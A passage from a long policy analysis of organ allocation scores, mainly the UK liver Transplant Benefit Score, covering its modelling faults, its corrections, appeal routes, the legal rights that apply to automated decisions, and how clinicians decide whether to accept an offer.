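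This study tests the formula, not what happened to real patients, and it doesn't prove that M1 is wrong. Older people may well die sooner than younger people with the same blood results. It is harder to believe that they die three times sooner, and M1 was built from data that are difficult to interpret. Doctors used to give livers to the sickest patients first, so many patients who would have died soon were transplanted and left the waiting-list records. NHSBT's statisticians corrected for this by giving extra weight to similar patients who stayed on the list, but they could only use the facts that the registry records.

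NHSBT's own simulations had shown a shift towards older patients. For patients on the list between April 2018 and March 2019, the table below compares the share of each age group that received a DBD liver with the share that would have received one under the revised score that NHSBT's working group recommended in 2021. The figures come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a companion to the methods paper with the same title.

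| Age | Patients | Transplanted in reality | Transplanted in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–29 | 96 | 51% | 39% |
| 30–39 | 109 | 39% | 38% |
| 40–49 | 171 | 38% | 31% |
| 50–59 | 409 | 45% | 41% |
| 60–69 | 379 | 55% | 63% |
| 70 and over | 15 | 33% | 80% |

The working group attributed the shift to cancer patients, who tend to be older and whom the revision was meant to help. That is probably only part of the explanation, because under the revision 16 more cancer patients got transplants, compared with 39 more people aged 60 or over. Surgeons' refusals may explain some of the difference, since they affected who got a liver in reality but not in the simulation.

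### Did fewer people die waiting?

The case for the scheme rests mainly on a 2024 paper by Allen, Taylor and colleagues in the *Journal of Hepatology*, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They built M1 and M2 from registry records, then simulated three rules on a separate group of patients: ranking by M1 alone (need), by M2 alone (survival after transplant) and by the difference between them. They also reported that under the real scheme, mortality on the waiting list was lower and survival after transplant was unchanged. Several of them had helped to design or run the scheme, which is a reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

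NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, covers a longer period and reports less favourable results. Outcomes for adults on the waiting list were clearly better in the scheme's best years than before it began, but no better in its worst years. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. Within two years of joining, the range was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after.

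A before-and-after comparison can't show how much the TBS contributed to the good results in those years. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period, and the TBS ranked the recipients of only about a third of the livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2020) noted that waiting-list survival had also been improving for most liver diseases among patients who joined the list between 2010 and 2016, before the score was in use.

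The 90-month review found no significant change in survival at 90 days or at one year after transplant. This is reassuring about safety, since survival might have fallen if the scheme had sent livers to much frailer people. It is little guide to years of life gained, because the review analysed survival only to one year, although the first recipients under the scheme passed five years in 2023.

These results don't contradict Attia and colleagues. A scheme that favours people who are close to death should reduce deaths on the waiting list in the short term, but younger patients can lose years of life they would otherwise have gained later.

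### Why the first version failed cancer patients

In a 2023 *Lancet* letter titled *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia and colleagues reported that the score could predict longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for a similar patient without it. Patients with cancer would then rank low because the formula treated them as safe to leave waiting.

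NHSBT's figures are consistent with this. In 2018–19, people with cancer were 21% of the patients in its simulations but received only 12% of the transplants. When statisticians applied the original score to that year's donors, a cancer patient ranked first for only 5% of the livers. Cancer patients probably received a larger share in practice, because centres refused some offers and those livers were then offered to lower-ranked patients.

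The methods paper suggests an explanation that doesn't require a programming error. M1 included the year each patient joined the list, because survival had changed over time. It had no value for years after 2012, so the software treated every new patient as if they had joined in the earliest year of the data. For patients without cancer that was 2006, the year with the highest hazard. Patients who joined in later years had between 0.21 and 0.80 times that hazard. For cancer patients it was 2009, a fairly safe year, with about half the hazard of 2010 and less than half that of 2011. The default made new patients without cancer look sicker than they were and probably made many cancer patients look healthier than they were.

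The tumour data also added very little to the cancer model. The estimated hazard for a patient with three or more tumours was 1.01 times that for a patient with one (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 2.72), so the true effect could have been a large increase or a large decrease.

NHSBT's statisticians then tested 14 versions of the score on the same 1,194 patients. Four of them show how much depended on the reference year:

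| Version of the score | Livers for which a cancer patient ranked first | Deaths and removals | Estimated patient-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5% | 49 | 4,086 |
| Newer data for M1, earliest reference year | 3% | 51 | 4,131 |
| Newer data for M1, latest reference year | 21% | 45 | 3,740 |
| Recommended version | 15% | 48 | 3,886 |

Changing the reference year, with the same data and variables, multiplied the cancer patients' share by seven but barely changed the number of deaths. The working group therefore couldn't use the mortality figures to decide which share was right, so it compared the versions with the cancer patients' 21% share of the list. It ruled out those that ranked a cancer patient first for less than 10% of livers, and also two that did so for 23% and 24%. This was a judgement about fairness between groups, and it was stricter about too much priority for cancer patients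 than too little, since the recommended version ranked them first for only 15%. That version was also estimated to produce 200 fewer patient-years than the original, but the estimate is unreliable because it depends on the same models and the same five-year window.

The recommended version relied on human judgement in another way. Few patients waited longer than two years, which made the observed survival curves unreliable, so the working group replaced them with curves built from published studies. For cancer patients, the group used survival data from people with early liver cancer who had seemed suitable for a transplant but never had one. It also dropped variables that did not reach statistical significance.

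In November 2019, about 20 months after the launch, NHSBT's Liver Advisory Group agreed to investigate the problem, which the scheme's monitoring committee had raised. In early 2020 a working group recalculated the score for everyone on the list using newer data. Its members thought the results matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for the others, so they kept revising it. They settled on a version in November 2021, and NHSBT updated the live score with the correction for cancer patients on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch.

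Checking a model against clinical opinion is a sensible way to catch absurd results. It would be a poor way to discover mistakes in clinical opinion, because developers rework a model only when its results conflict with doctors' views.

### Eight days in September 2019

The quickest correction reversed a software change. On 11 September 2019, NHSBT introduced new kidney and pancreas schemes, and an unexpected and untested change to the liver scheme went live with them. The change altered how many patients appeared as named candidates on the match run. NHSBT removed it on 19 September.

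The 90-month review doesn't report the cause, who noticed or whether anyone missed an offer. The timing suggests that the liver rules shared some code or settings with the schemes that staff meant to change. At the scheme's average rate, about 18 DBD livers would have become available in those eight days, though some would have gone to urgent patients before the TBS list was used.

Staff who make offers every day could notice this fault because a liver that would normally produce a long list of names suddenly produced a different number. The cancer fault left the list at a normal length and in a plausible order, so only someone counting results over months could detect it.

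### The penalty for being in hospital

The 2022 update introduced a new fault. Among patients without cancer, the revised M1 put the hazard of dying or becoming too ill for a transplant while on the list at 0.55 times as high for those in hospital as for similar patients at home. In the original model the ratio was 0.98, or practically no effect. M2 put the hazard after a transplant at 1.20 times as high for the patients in hospital.

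Both numbers pushed inpatients down the list. For a patient at home, the models might estimate a 60% chance of surviving a year without a transplant and a 90% chance with one. If that patient were admitted to hospital with the same blood results, the estimates would change to 76% and 88%, cutting the apparent benefit of a transplant from 30 percentage points to 12.

On 23 May 2023, after discussions in the monitoring committee and the Liver Advisory Group's core group, NHSBT set the inpatient effect to zero in the models for patients without cancer. The fault had by then been live for 231 days. NHSBT gave no reason for the change in the 90-month review, but the hazard ratios suggest an obvious one.

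NHSBT could have caught this earlier. The results paper of November 2021 shows that in 2018–19, 15 of 122 inpatients (12%) died or became too ill for a transplant, compared with 46 of 1,072 outpatients (4%). The paper found no worrying pattern among the simulated deaths. This raw comparison doesn't hold blood results and diagnosis constant, as the model's hazard ratio does, so both could be right. Still, a model that nearly halves the estimated risk for inpatients, when their raw rate was three times that of outpatients, should be checked closely before it is used to rank patients.

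The rule of keeping only statistically significant variables may have made the mistake easier. The inpatient effect met that rule, with a p-value of 0.04. A significance test checks whether an association could easily be due to chance. It doesn't show whether patients are safer in hospital or whether the sickest inpatients got livers quickly and so dropped out of the waiting-list data.

On paper, the current TBS still uses inpatient status. NHSBT's October 2025 liver policy lists it among the score's 16 patient characteristics, alongside 6 donor characteristics. A patient who read the policy would reasonably think that going into hospital affected their place in the ranking.

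### Who can change the score

A surgeon can raise a patient's TBS only by sending in new data. A surgeon who thinks the ranking is wrong can refuse the liver for the named patient but cannot give it to another patient at the same centre.

Doctors have much more freedom with DCD livers, which made up about a quarter of transplants in the first 90 months. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), calls this arrangement a lifeline. PSC scars the bile ducts and often begins in people's twenties and thirties. The charity argues that centres have used DCD livers to help patients whom the TBS disadvantages. If so, the score's faults still expose those patients to greater risk, because graft failure is roughly twice as likely with a DCD liver, according to NHSBT's policy.

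The monitoring committee watches the results, and the Liver Advisory Group and its working groups propose changes to the formula. An NHSBT group for clinical audit, risk and effectiveness now approves the liver policy, a role it took over after NHSBT disbanded the Transplant Policy Review Committee in 2020.

After that, somebody has to alter the software. Setting one effect to zero is probably easy, but changing the route that livers take is not. A working group at NHS Blood and Transplant agreed that livers refused by everyone on the variant list should pass to named patients on the other list, but this had to wait for "significant IT changes". PSC Support, citing a draft of the 2025 review, says that some agreed adjustments have still not been made after more than five years.

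NHS Blood and Transplant (2019) also warned early on, in a paper about living donation, that the new scheme "may disadvantage selected cohorts of patients". The committees seem to have been better at spotting problems than at getting the scheme changed.

### The 2025 review

NHSBT set up a formal review to decide whether to keep or change the scheme. According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the review sought the views of patients, the public and clinicians, and its recommendations were to go to NHSBT's medical director and senior managers. Doug Thorburn, who led the review committee, knew the system well but was not an outsider. He had chaired the Liver Advisory Group during the 2022 re-estimation and co-written the 2024 paper defending the scheme.

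In April 2025, patient charities asked the committee to have the calculation peer reviewed and published in a form patients could follow, to reconsider the weight given to age, and to count quality of life (PSC Support, *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response*, 2025).

NHSBT's methods paper shows why peer review would help. Two of its tables appear to swap the rows for bilirubin and creatinine, though the error may be only in the document and not in the software. The paper also rounds its numbers too heavily for anyone to recompute a score. For example, it gives the hazard ratio for age squared as 1.00, but at age 60 that ratio is raised to the power of 3,600. A true value of 1.001 would multiply the hazard by about 37, and 1.002 by about 1,330.

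PSC Support's response of 29 September 2025 describes the committee's main proposals, as they stood in draft version 11.2:

- A score based on need would replace the TBS, with clinical factors beyond UKELD and, if possible, a measure of quality of life.
- The scheme would not use age as an unadjusted variable.
- Patients and doctors would have a tool for calculating priority scores.
- Cancer and variant syndromes would join a single list, with standard extra points for some diagnoses.

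The draft also proposed an appeals process. PSC Support backed these changes but wanted centres to keep control of DCD livers until the new scheme had proved fair.

Dropping the prediction of survival after transplant would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. M2 for patients without cancer had a concordance of only about 0.6, as weak as the US model of how long a donor heart will last, and the five-year cap shrank the differences in its predictions. The loss would be greater if a better model became available, because under a score based purely on need, a liver can go to somebody who is unlikely to survive the operation.

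A score based on need would not by itself help younger patients. The age gap that Attia and colleagues found came almost entirely from M1, the need half of the TBS. If NHSBT kept M1 and dropped M2, older patients would still come first. Helping younger patients therefore depends on the proposal on age, and its word "unadjusted" could mean that the new scheme leaves age out altogether or keeps it with a smaller weight. If older patients do deteriorate faster, leaving age out would mean more of them die waiting.

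Extra points for a diagnosis would help people with PSC more directly, but NHSBT would first have to establish how disadvantaged they are. PSC Support reports that they wait longer. In 2018–19, however, 50% of the PSC patients in NHSBT's simulation data received a DBD liver, compared with 47% of all patients. One early year is not enough to establish whether they are disadvantaged, and the 2022 update may have made things worse for them, because its M2 gives PSC patients 1.51 times the post-transplant hazard of patients with alcoholic liver disease.

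The public calculator looks like the cheapest of these reforms and might have prevented the most trouble. Anyone could have entered a patient's details, changed "outpatient" to "inpatient" and seen the score fall. A hepatologist could have checked the effect of cancer on the score in the same way.

In November 2025, NHSBT's statisticians were still working out what the recommendations would do, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, had served on the working group behind the 2022 update, and Mumford heads NHSBT's transplant statistics. The announcement appears to be the most recent public statement on progress, and it gave no date for a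 new score.

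## Exceptions, appeals and legal rights of review

Committees can take years to correct an allocation score, which is too slow for a patient who is already very ill. An exception is quicker, because people change one patient's eligibility or rank without changing the formula. The US has a national system for raising the scores of individual liver patients. The UK's national appeals panel decides who may join the liver list, but patients already on it have had no clear way to appeal against their ranking.

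### How a US liver exception works

Exceptions are for patients whose MELD score understates how urgently they need a transplant. For example, a patient with liver cancer may have a low score because their liver still works well enough, while the tumour grows until a transplant can no longer cure it.

Patients can't apply for an exception themselves. According to OPTN's *Updates to National Liver Review Board Guidance and Further Alignment with LI-RADS*, their transplant programme may request a higher score when they need a liver more urgently than the calculated score indicates. OPTN policy lists standard exceptions for certain diagnoses, and a patient who meets the criteria for one of them gets the higher score without a review.

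Other requests go to the National Liver Review Board, a nationwide pool of liver transplant physicians and surgeons. Five of them vote on each request, and four must agree. If they don't decide within 21 days, the patient gets the score the programme asked for. A programme can appeal against a refusal. OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board* describes an Appeals Review Team of nine randomly selected board members, who discuss the case by conference call. After that, the programme can take the case to OPTN's liver committee.

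OPTN ties most exception scores to the median MELD at transplant, which is the middle score among recent recipients near the donor hospital. A patient who meets the standard criteria for liver cancer normally keeps the calculated score for the first six months and then gets three points less than the median. Suppose the median is 28 and patient K, who has liver cancer, has waited long enough to get 25:

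| Patient | Calculated MELD | Score after K's exception | Place before | Place after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 27 | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| L | 24 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| M | 19 | 19 | 3 | 4 |
| K | 12 | 25 | 4 | 2 |

K's blood results haven't changed, but K moves up because policy-makers decided that the danger from the tumour deserves roughly the same priority as a MELD score of 25. L and M each drop a place, and their doctors are not consulted. Tying the exception to the median also keeps its effect steady. A fixed score of 25 would give a patient much less priority in an area where most recipients have scores above 30.

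### When exceptions become routine

Until May 2019, separate boards in 11 US regions decided exception requests. Their refusal rates differed, so a patient's chance of getting extra points depended partly on where they were listed. Decisions have been faster under the national board that replaced them, and patients with and without exception scores have had comparable outcomes on the waiting list. The comparable outcomes are mildly reassuring, because patients with exceptions would probably do much better than the others if reviewers were giving points to people in little danger.

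Some kinds of request succeed so often that reviewing them may be little more than a formality. At a June meeting of the board's subcommittee, summarised by OPTN (2025), the chair wondered whether to streamline or automate approvals for diagnoses with high approval rates. One member suggested automatic approval for treated cancer patients whose programme reports no remaining tumour.

Automatic approval would save reviewers' time and treat identical forms identically. However, the centre that wants the liver would supply the report, and no outside doctor would read it before the patient moved up the list. The false dialysis entries in Germany relied on the same weakness. The forms can also be too vague for a program to judge. In data the liver committee discussed in August, OPTN (2025) counted 44 cancer requests that gave the treatment only as "Other" and 4 that named histotripsy, which breaks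 up tumours with ultrasound. OPTN has proposed a safer compromise for adult patients, in which each diagnosis has a recommended score and reviewers can depart from it.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret by itself. Centres may be sending only strong cases, or reviewers may be reluctant to refuse colleagues whose votes they will need later. A more informative approach would be to compare the waiting-list death rates of patients with exceptions and other patients at the same priority level, adjusting for how quickly each group gets organs.

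Under US heart policy, a doctor can request an exception that gives a patient a higher status if the patient's urgency and potential benefit are comparable to those of patients who already qualify for it. The exception takes effect before a regional board reviews it. If the board refuses the request after the patient has received a heart, the decision comes too late to help the person who would otherwise have received that heart.

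Frequent exceptions weaken a ranking if doctors use them mainly for patients who are less ill. Suppose 20 patients meet the written criteria for a high status, and each has a 10% risk of dying within six weeks. If doctors obtain exceptions for 10 more patients, whose risk is only 4%, the average risk at that status falls to 8%, and one patient in three there is in much less danger than the status implies. If the 10 extra patients also had a 10% risk, the exceptions would improve the ranking by including people whom the criteria missed.

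The proposed US heart score was better than the existing rules at putting the sickest patients first, but this is only indirect evidence about exceptions. Exceptions could explain some of the difference, and rules that give priority for particular treatments probably explain some of it too.

### The UK panel decides who may join the list

The UK's National Appeals Panel considers liver patients who don't meet the national criteria for joining the waiting list. Under NHS Blood and Transplant's *Liver Transplantation* (2026), the selection policy in force since 17 March 2026, any clinician at a designated transplant centre may apply. Each of the seven UK liver centres has one vote, except the applicant's centre, and an appeal succeeds if four centres support it. The panel should decide a non-emergency case within five working days. If it hasn't decided after seven, the chair decides. Nobody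 can appeal against the result.

The panel may approve a patient who has a more than 50% chance of being alive with an acceptable quality of life five years after a transplant and a more than 9% risk of dying from liver disease within a year without one. It may also approve a patient whose liver disease makes life unbearable despite full treatment, if a transplant would correct this.

Between January 2011 and December 2020, centres brought 149 appeals, about 15 a year.

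| Patients | Appeals | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, super-urgent | 56 | 52 (93%) |
| Adults, elective | 83 | 66 (80%) |
| Children | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Super-urgent patients are likely to die within days without a new liver, while elective patients can wait longer. Of the 118 adults whom the panel approved, 95 had a transplant. Ten of the others became too ill for one, and two died before a liver became available. Nine of the ten children had transplants, and six were alive at their last follow-up.

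Among the adults who had transplants, 98% were alive after one year and 90% after five. Recent national figures for adults having a planned first transplant are about 95% and 83%. The panel's patients did well considering that nearly half of them had emergency transplants and a fifth were on ventilators. But their median age was 39, which probably helped, and the survival figures leave out everyone who never had a transplant. The results suggest that the panel approved reasonable cases, but they can't show whether its refusals were right, because none of the 19 adults it turned down had a transplant after the appeal.

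Twelve of those 19 had cancer, including some with cancer of the bile ducts. The 2026 policy includes criteria for one type of bile duct cancer and for some other tumours that have spread to the liver. It also has a registration route for patients whose chronic liver disease suddenly becomes much worse. No national rule covered those patients during the study, so centres sometimes used the appeals panel. The panel may recommend such changes to the policy. A rule is fairer than repeated appeals because it also helps patients whose doctors would not have thought to apply.

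Approval lets a patient join the list but gives them no extra priority on it. An elective patient enters the ordinary ranking, and the panel can't change anybody's TBS. Super-urgent approval affects the order of offers much more, because super-urgent patients get offers before everyone else. Even then, the panel only decides which list the patient joins, and blood group and time of registration determine their place on it.

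This division matters to patients who qualify for a transplant because of poor quality of life. Severe symptoms can justify putting someone on the list, but the TBS doesn't count them, and the separate list for variant syndromes ranks by waiting time. In a testimonial in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a patient describes itching from liver disease so intense that sleep was almost impossible. The patient joined the variant list and received a liver two years after assessment.

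### Can a UK patient appeal against their ranking?

*Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, a 2024 critique by Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, relied on a *Financial Times* investigation from November 2023. The investigation followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions, who found out about the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS) by accident. She learned that no doctor could override her score and that there was no appeals process. When she asked the health service to explain the score, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web app that calculated it, built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison and his team.

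In its June 2025 transparency record, NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) tells patients that they can challenge the information used and "seek human intervention" if they have questions about their position on a match run. They can do this through their clinical team, a patient group, a charity or NHSBT itself.

Both accounts could be accurate. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) passes challenges to the relevant advisory group, among others. If a blood result is wrong, somebody can presumably correct it before the next match run. But the record doesn't show that anyone may move a patient up when the data are right and the formula ranks the patient too low. NHSBT's liver policy mentions mechanisms for allocating organs in "exceptional cases", but doesn't describe them in that passage.

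NHSBT's own review of the liver scheme is the best evidence that patients had no effective way to appeal their ranking. According to PSC Support's *NLOS* response of September 2025, the draft review recommended an appeals process for prioritisation. The charity wanted its "immediate introduction" and reported that patients were anxious and frustrated because they could not query their priority. When Manas announced in December 2025 that the review was moving to implementation, he didn't mention appeals.

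Sending complaints to an advisory group is a poor substitute for an appeal. Narayanan and colleagues note that the Liver Advisory Group meets every six months. They also quote a patient group that objected to the score's five-year limit in 2015, three years before its launch. Patient charities were still asking NHSBT to reconsider it in April 2025.

An appeals process would create unfairness of its own. Confident patients and those with persistent doctors would appeal more often, and each successful appeal would move somebody else down the list. Publishing the grounds for extra priority and the results of appeals would reduce this problem. Patients would also need to see their scores, which the charity PSC Support considers essential for any appeal to work. PSC Support wants the process to be open to everyone, whereas the US liver board and the UK panel accept applications only from clinicians.

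Doctors already have more say over the super-urgent list. Every UK liver centre can see anonymised details of the patients on it, and a centre that doubts a registration can question the doctor who made it. If this doesn't settle the matter, NHS Blood and Transplant's selection policy allows the chair of the Liver Advisory Group to have the patient suspended while the case is discussed. Centres have a reason to look for mistakes in each other's registrations because their own patients are competing for the same livers, but they have no such reason to speak up for another centre's patient who ranks too low.

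Surgeons can also change the order of super-urgent offers by agreement. A centre with two patients on the list may ask to use a liver for the lower-ranked one if its surgeon first talks to surgeons at the centres whose patients rank above that patient. NHSBT records the outcome but doesn't arrange for a later liver to be given in return.

### Livers that centres allocate themselves

For livers from DCD donors, the local centre chooses among its own patients, so it can do much of what an appeal would do. If it declines the liver, the offer goes to linked centres and then to any others that have registered an interest. NHS Blood and Transplant states that most centres choose the patient with the greatest need but also consider factors such as size, the cause of the liver disease and how long the organ will be without a blood supply.

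A surgeon can therefore help a 30-year-old with severe symptoms and a low TBS without asking a committee. PSC Support reports that this discretion has shortened waits for some people with PSC.

A liver donated after circulatory death (DCD) is an option only if the patient's centre gets a suitable one and the patient accepts the higher risk of graft failure. A patient at another centre may need the liver more, but the first centre doesn't have to compare the two. Each centre gets DCD livers from an area sized to reflect its share of new registrations, which evens out the supply between centres but not between patients. Within a centre, a patient passed over for a DCD liver may have even less to challenge than one ranked low by the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS), because there is no score to recalculate. NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) criticised its former system of local choice as neither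 equitable nor transparent, and DCD allocation still largely resembles that system.

### Review rights in US law

42 CFR Part 121, the main US rule on organ allocation, governs OPTN's allocation policies whatever software carries them out, so it applies to a rule-based match run. The policies must rest on sound medical judgement. OPTN must review them periodically and have procedures for reviewing how transplant programmes apply them to patients, either beforehand or afterwards as appropriate.

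Anyone may send the Secretary of Health and Human Services written criticism of how OPTN does its job. The Secretary can reject it, order OPTN to revise a policy or take other action. The rule lets a hospital appeal to the Secretary if it is refused OPTN membership, but it gives patients no comparable right to appeal their place on a match run.

Courts have occasionally intervened in allocation. In June 2013, Sarah Murnaghan, a 10-year-old with cystic fibrosis, was dying in a Philadelphia hospital. Under the rules at the time, children under 12 could get adult lungs only after adults and adolescents in the area had turned them down. A federal judge temporarily suspended the age rule for her, and staff created a second record so that the software would treat her as a 12-year-old. OPTN then set up a way for other young children to request the same exception. Sarah received adult lungs a week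 after the order and, when those failed, a second pair three days later.

The judge's order probably saved her life, but the patients who would otherwise have been offered those lungs took no part in the case. OPTN's new exception process was better than more lawsuits because it gave families without a lawyer the same chance and left the decision to doctors, who could also consider other patients.

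Discrimination law provides another route. A 2024 federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits hospitals and other bodies that receive federal health funding from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. From 1 May 2025, they had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

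The definition includes tools that aren't automated, so a simple rule-based score isn't exempt. It is less clear whether a whole match run counts as a tool that supports clinical decisions, and which organisation would be responsible for it. The case for applying the rule is strongest for a hospital that uses scores such as MELD in its own decisions about patients. The rule doesn't ban every use of a protected characteristic. For example, a good defence of MELD's extra points for women would be that they correct an earlier underestimate of how ill women were.

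This rule specifically covers tools that support human decisions, so it would still apply when a surgeon makes the final decision. A patient who never got an organ offer could complain to the health department's Office for Civil Rights. An investigation might change how hospitals use the tool, but it would come much too late for the patient to receive a particular organ.

### Automated decisions in EU and UK law

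Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the law authorises the decision and provides safeguards. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article in UK law with more permissive rules but kept strict limits on automated decisions that use health data. Under the UK rules, a decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". People subject to a significant decision of this kind must be able to get information about it, put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

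Neither law requires the software to learn from data, so a rule-based match run could fall under both. It is harder to say whether a surgeon's later acceptance of the organ makes the process a human one rather than an automated one. NHS Blood and Transplant emphasises that clinicians make the final decision to accept or decline an organ. For a patient who gets an offer, this is a good argument that the process is human, because a surgeon considers the organ and the patient together.

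A surgeon's decision whether to accept an organ is a much weaker safeguard for patients lower on the list than for the patient offered it. Suppose software ranks ten patients for a liver, and the first patient's surgeon accepts it. That decision concerned only the first patient, and no clinician has considered whether the tenth patient should have been first. The staff who made the offer followed the list, and the people who wrote the rules never looked at the tenth patient's case.

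A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, supports this argument. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to make a loan. An allocation score arguably has a similar role, since staff offer organs in the order it produces. UK courts don't have to follow the judgment but may take it into account.

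The comparison isn't exact, because a low credit score can lead directly to a refusal, whereas a patient in tenth place on a match run may still get an offer if nine surgeons decline. Losing one place on one list may also be too small an effect to count as significant under the law. The patient would have a much stronger case if the software had excluded them as ineligible, or if the same formula had kept placing them too low for months.

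A successful claim could force NHSBT to have a person examine the patient's ranking before later offers, but it wouldn't get back a liver already transplanted into someone else. Whether or not a decision is automated, patients can also ask for the personal data an organisation holds about them and have mistakes corrected, usually within a month. This may be the most practical legal remedy for a wrong diagnosis code or blood group.

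### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Overseers must understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to disregard its output or stop it. High-risk systems include some that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, some that triage emergency patients, and AI medical devices that need outside certification.

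These duties aren't in force yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as deciding eligibility for healthcare, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An ordinary match run would probably fall outside the EU AI Act, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A score such as the Transplant Benefit Score is harder to classify, because people set the formula but estimated its weights from data on past patients. A machine-learning model that ranked patients would be much more likely to count as AI. The Act doesn't govern NHS Blood and Transplant's allocation of UK organs to UK patients, but it could apply to Eurotransplant and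 to national schemes inside the EU.

Where the Act does apply, the choice of overseer will matter a great deal to patients who never get an offer. A surgeon deciding whether to accept a liver sees one patient's file and has no reason to notice that someone at another hospital is ranked too low. To protect that person, the overseer would need to see the whole ranked list and have the authority to correct it before the first offer goes out.

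## Accepting or declining an offer

When a transplant centre receives an offer, usually for a named patient, a clinician has the donor's file and a short time to decide (an hour in the US). The clinician can accept the organ or wait for another, which may be better or worse, or may not come while the patient is still fit for surgery.

Some important facts aren't available when a transplant team decides on an offer. Fat in a donor liver affects how well it will work, but surgeons often can't judge the amount until they retrieve the organ. For this reason, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Mehew, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) could not include fat in its model of which livers go unused.

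Patients seldom take part in deciding whether to accept an offer. According to the Health Research Authority's *Artificial Intelligence for Decision Making in Kidney Transplant*, which summarises an Oxford study, UK doctors rarely discuss the details of an offer with the patient and lack tools for predicting what would happen if the offer were declined.

### The same kidney for two patients

If survival is the aim, accepting is worth the number of years the patient can expect to live with this organ. Declining is worth

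p × (w + L) + (1 − p) × u

where p is the chance of reaching a better organ, w is the wait for it, L is expected survival after that later transplant, and u is expected survival if it never comes. Here are two invented patients who are each offered the same kidney from an elderly donor:

| | Patient G, aged 64 | Patient H, aged 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | On dialysis, with antibodies that rule out most donors | Not yet on dialysis, easy to match |
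| Expected survival if the centre accepts | 10 years | 22 years |
| Wait for a better kidney (w) | 3 years | 1 year |
| Chance of reaching it (p) | 50% | 98% |
| Survival after the better transplant (L) | 12 years | 27 years |
| Survival if it never comes (u) | 2 years | 1 year |
| Expected survival if the centre declines | 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 2 = 8.5 years | 0.98 × 28 + 0.02 × 1 = 27.5 years |

G should take the kidney and H should wait. Waiting would be better for G, though, if G's chance of reaching a better kidney were above about 62%. A surgeon could easily misjudge that chance by 12 percentage points, which would be enough to change the decision. Accepting would make sense for H only if H's chance were below 78%.

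National figures give only a rough starting point for p. *Modelling Patient Outcomes after Listing for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplantation* followed 13,200 people on the UK kidney list. Five years after joining, 64% had received a transplant, 9% had died waiting, 13% had left the list for other reasons and 14% were still on it. Age, blood group, antibodies and dialysis affected how long a patient waited, so the average could badly mislead a surgeon about G.

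Patients may prefer an earlier transplant to a longer-lasting kidney. *Transplant Trial Watch* describes an experiment in which Mehrotra and colleagues gave 605 US patients hypothetical offers. The average patient would accept a kidney expected to last 6.5 years rather than wait two more years for one expected to last 11. Younger patients and those not yet on dialysis were more willing to wait. A surgeon who declines the 6.5-year kidney to protect the patient may therefore be refusing an offer the patient would have accepted.

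### How often clinicians decline

US centres turn down most hearts and livers offered to the patient ranked first. *Risk Aversion, Organ Utilization and Changing Behavior*, a review, cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which centres accepted 6,302 of 19,703 hearts (32.0%) for that patient. Goldberg and colleagues found that centres accepted 8,882 of 23,740 livers (37.4%). Individual heart centres accepted between 12.3% and 61.5% of first-rank offers, even after adjustment for differences in donors, patients and geography.

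Adjustment can't remove every difference between the offers that centres receive, so it helps to show different doctors the same offer. Schutter, Sanders and colleagues (2023), in *Considerable Variability Among Transplant Nephrologists in Judging Deceased Donor Kidney Offers*, did this with 60 kidney specialists from all seven Dutch transplant centres, using six real offers from 2019. All six were of doubtful kidneys from donors aged 50 or over. The doctors estimated the risk that the patient would die, lose the kidney or have very poor kidney function within a year, then said whether they would accept the kidney.

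The doctors' agreement had a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed about both how high the risk was and how much risk was tolerable. Doctors at one centre never accepted a kidney if they estimated the risk at more than 35%, while those at some other centres accepted kidneys at 40% to 60%. For some offers, more than 80% of the doctors at one centre accepted and more than 80% at another declined.

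These results probably exaggerate everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose borderline kidneys and some centres had only about five respondents. But judgement matters for borderline kidneys. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) reported from its own simulations of US offers that doctors within one hospital can also differ widely.

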